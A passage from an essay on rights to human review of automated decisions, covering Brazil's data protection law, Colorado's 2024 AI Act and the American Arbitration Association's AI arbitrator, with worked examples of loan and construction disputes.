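### Brazil removes the person

Brazil is the clearest example of a country that considered requiring a human reviewer and decided against it. Its 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a "natural person" review decisions that software had made alone. A temporary presidential measure removed those words before the law came into force. In 2019 Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement, but the president vetoed it and the veto stood. The government argued that compulsory human review would harm many companies' business models, especially those of start-ups, and interfere with credit risk analysis.

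The right to request a review remained, but without any rule about who or what should carry it out. A Brazilian lender could give the loan appeal to a second system, and might even argue that running the same model again was a review.

The law does let people ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision, which they can use in an appeal. If the company refuses because the information is a commercial secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. This is about as close as any of these laws comes to Huq's preference for audits over a right to a human decision, though the audit is optional and covers only discrimination.

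Metikoš notes that a committee of jurists in Brazil proposed an AI law in 2022 that included rights for people affected by AI systems, and contrasts the proposal with the European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, which gave them no right to an explanation.

The Brazilian change would be a good test of the value of human review, if anyone had the data. Researchers could compare how long appeals took and how often they succeeded at lenders that kept human reviewers and at lenders that didn't. They would have to allow for other differences between the lenders, since one that voluntarily pays for human review may also keep better records.

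### Colorado and the feasible human

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. Colorado tried to create one for important decisions in areas such as lending, employment and housing. Under the state's 2024 AI Act, a lender that used a covered AI system to refuse a loan would have to give its main reasons, let the applicant correct inaccurate personal data, and offer an appeal. The appeal would have to allow for human review "if technically feasible". No appeal would be required if it would not be in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger someone's life.

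The separate right to correct data is well designed, because the applicant could have the false missed payment removed without persuading anyone about the illness, and could then use the appeal only to present the doctor's letter.

The condition about feasibility is harder to understand. It is nearly always technically possible for a person to read a file, and the usual obstacle is cost, so the condition read literally would excuse almost nobody. A lender might instead argue that human review was not feasible because no person could review a complex model's reasoning. Whether that argument works depends on what the reviewer is supposed to review, which is the question Lyons and colleagues raised. A person may be unable to retrace the model's calculation but still able to decide whether to make the loan.

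The 2024 text also left enforcement to the state's attorney general. An applicant whose lender ignored an appeal could report the lender but could not sue under the Act. In 2025 legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026, which gave them more time to debate the law's contents. The text is therefore better evidence of what lawmakers thought a fair appeal should include than of what appellants have received.

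### An arbitrator that shows its summary

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator lets each side check the AI's summary of its case before the AI drafts a decision, which none of the four laws requires.

Suppose a builder claims $200,000 for delays and submits a weather log to show that storms stopped the work. If the AI's summary leaves out the log, the builder can say so before the draft is written. In an ordinary appeal, people usually discover such an omission only when they read the refusal, if they discover it at all. The same step would help the loan applicant, who would see from a summary that read "applicant reports ill health" that the system had missed the recovery.

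The AI might still list the weather log correctly but give it too little weight. The builder never sees the draft, so could not object to this.

The human arbitrator who reviews the draft has an unusually heavy responsibility, because they are likely to be the last person who can correct a factual mistake. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, obvious bias or a refusal to hear important evidence, but not normally for an ordinary mistake about the facts. If the AI misjudges the weather log and the arbitrator approves the draft, the builder will probably have to accept the loss.

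The association's early figures cover the time and money the system saves, but they can't show how much its arbitrators add. To show that, the association would need to publish how often arbitrators change the result of a draft and how often they change only the wording. A low rate of changes would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators had stopped looking closely. The association could find out which by having some arbitrators decide a sample of disputes before they see the AI's drafts, then comparing their decisions with the drafts.
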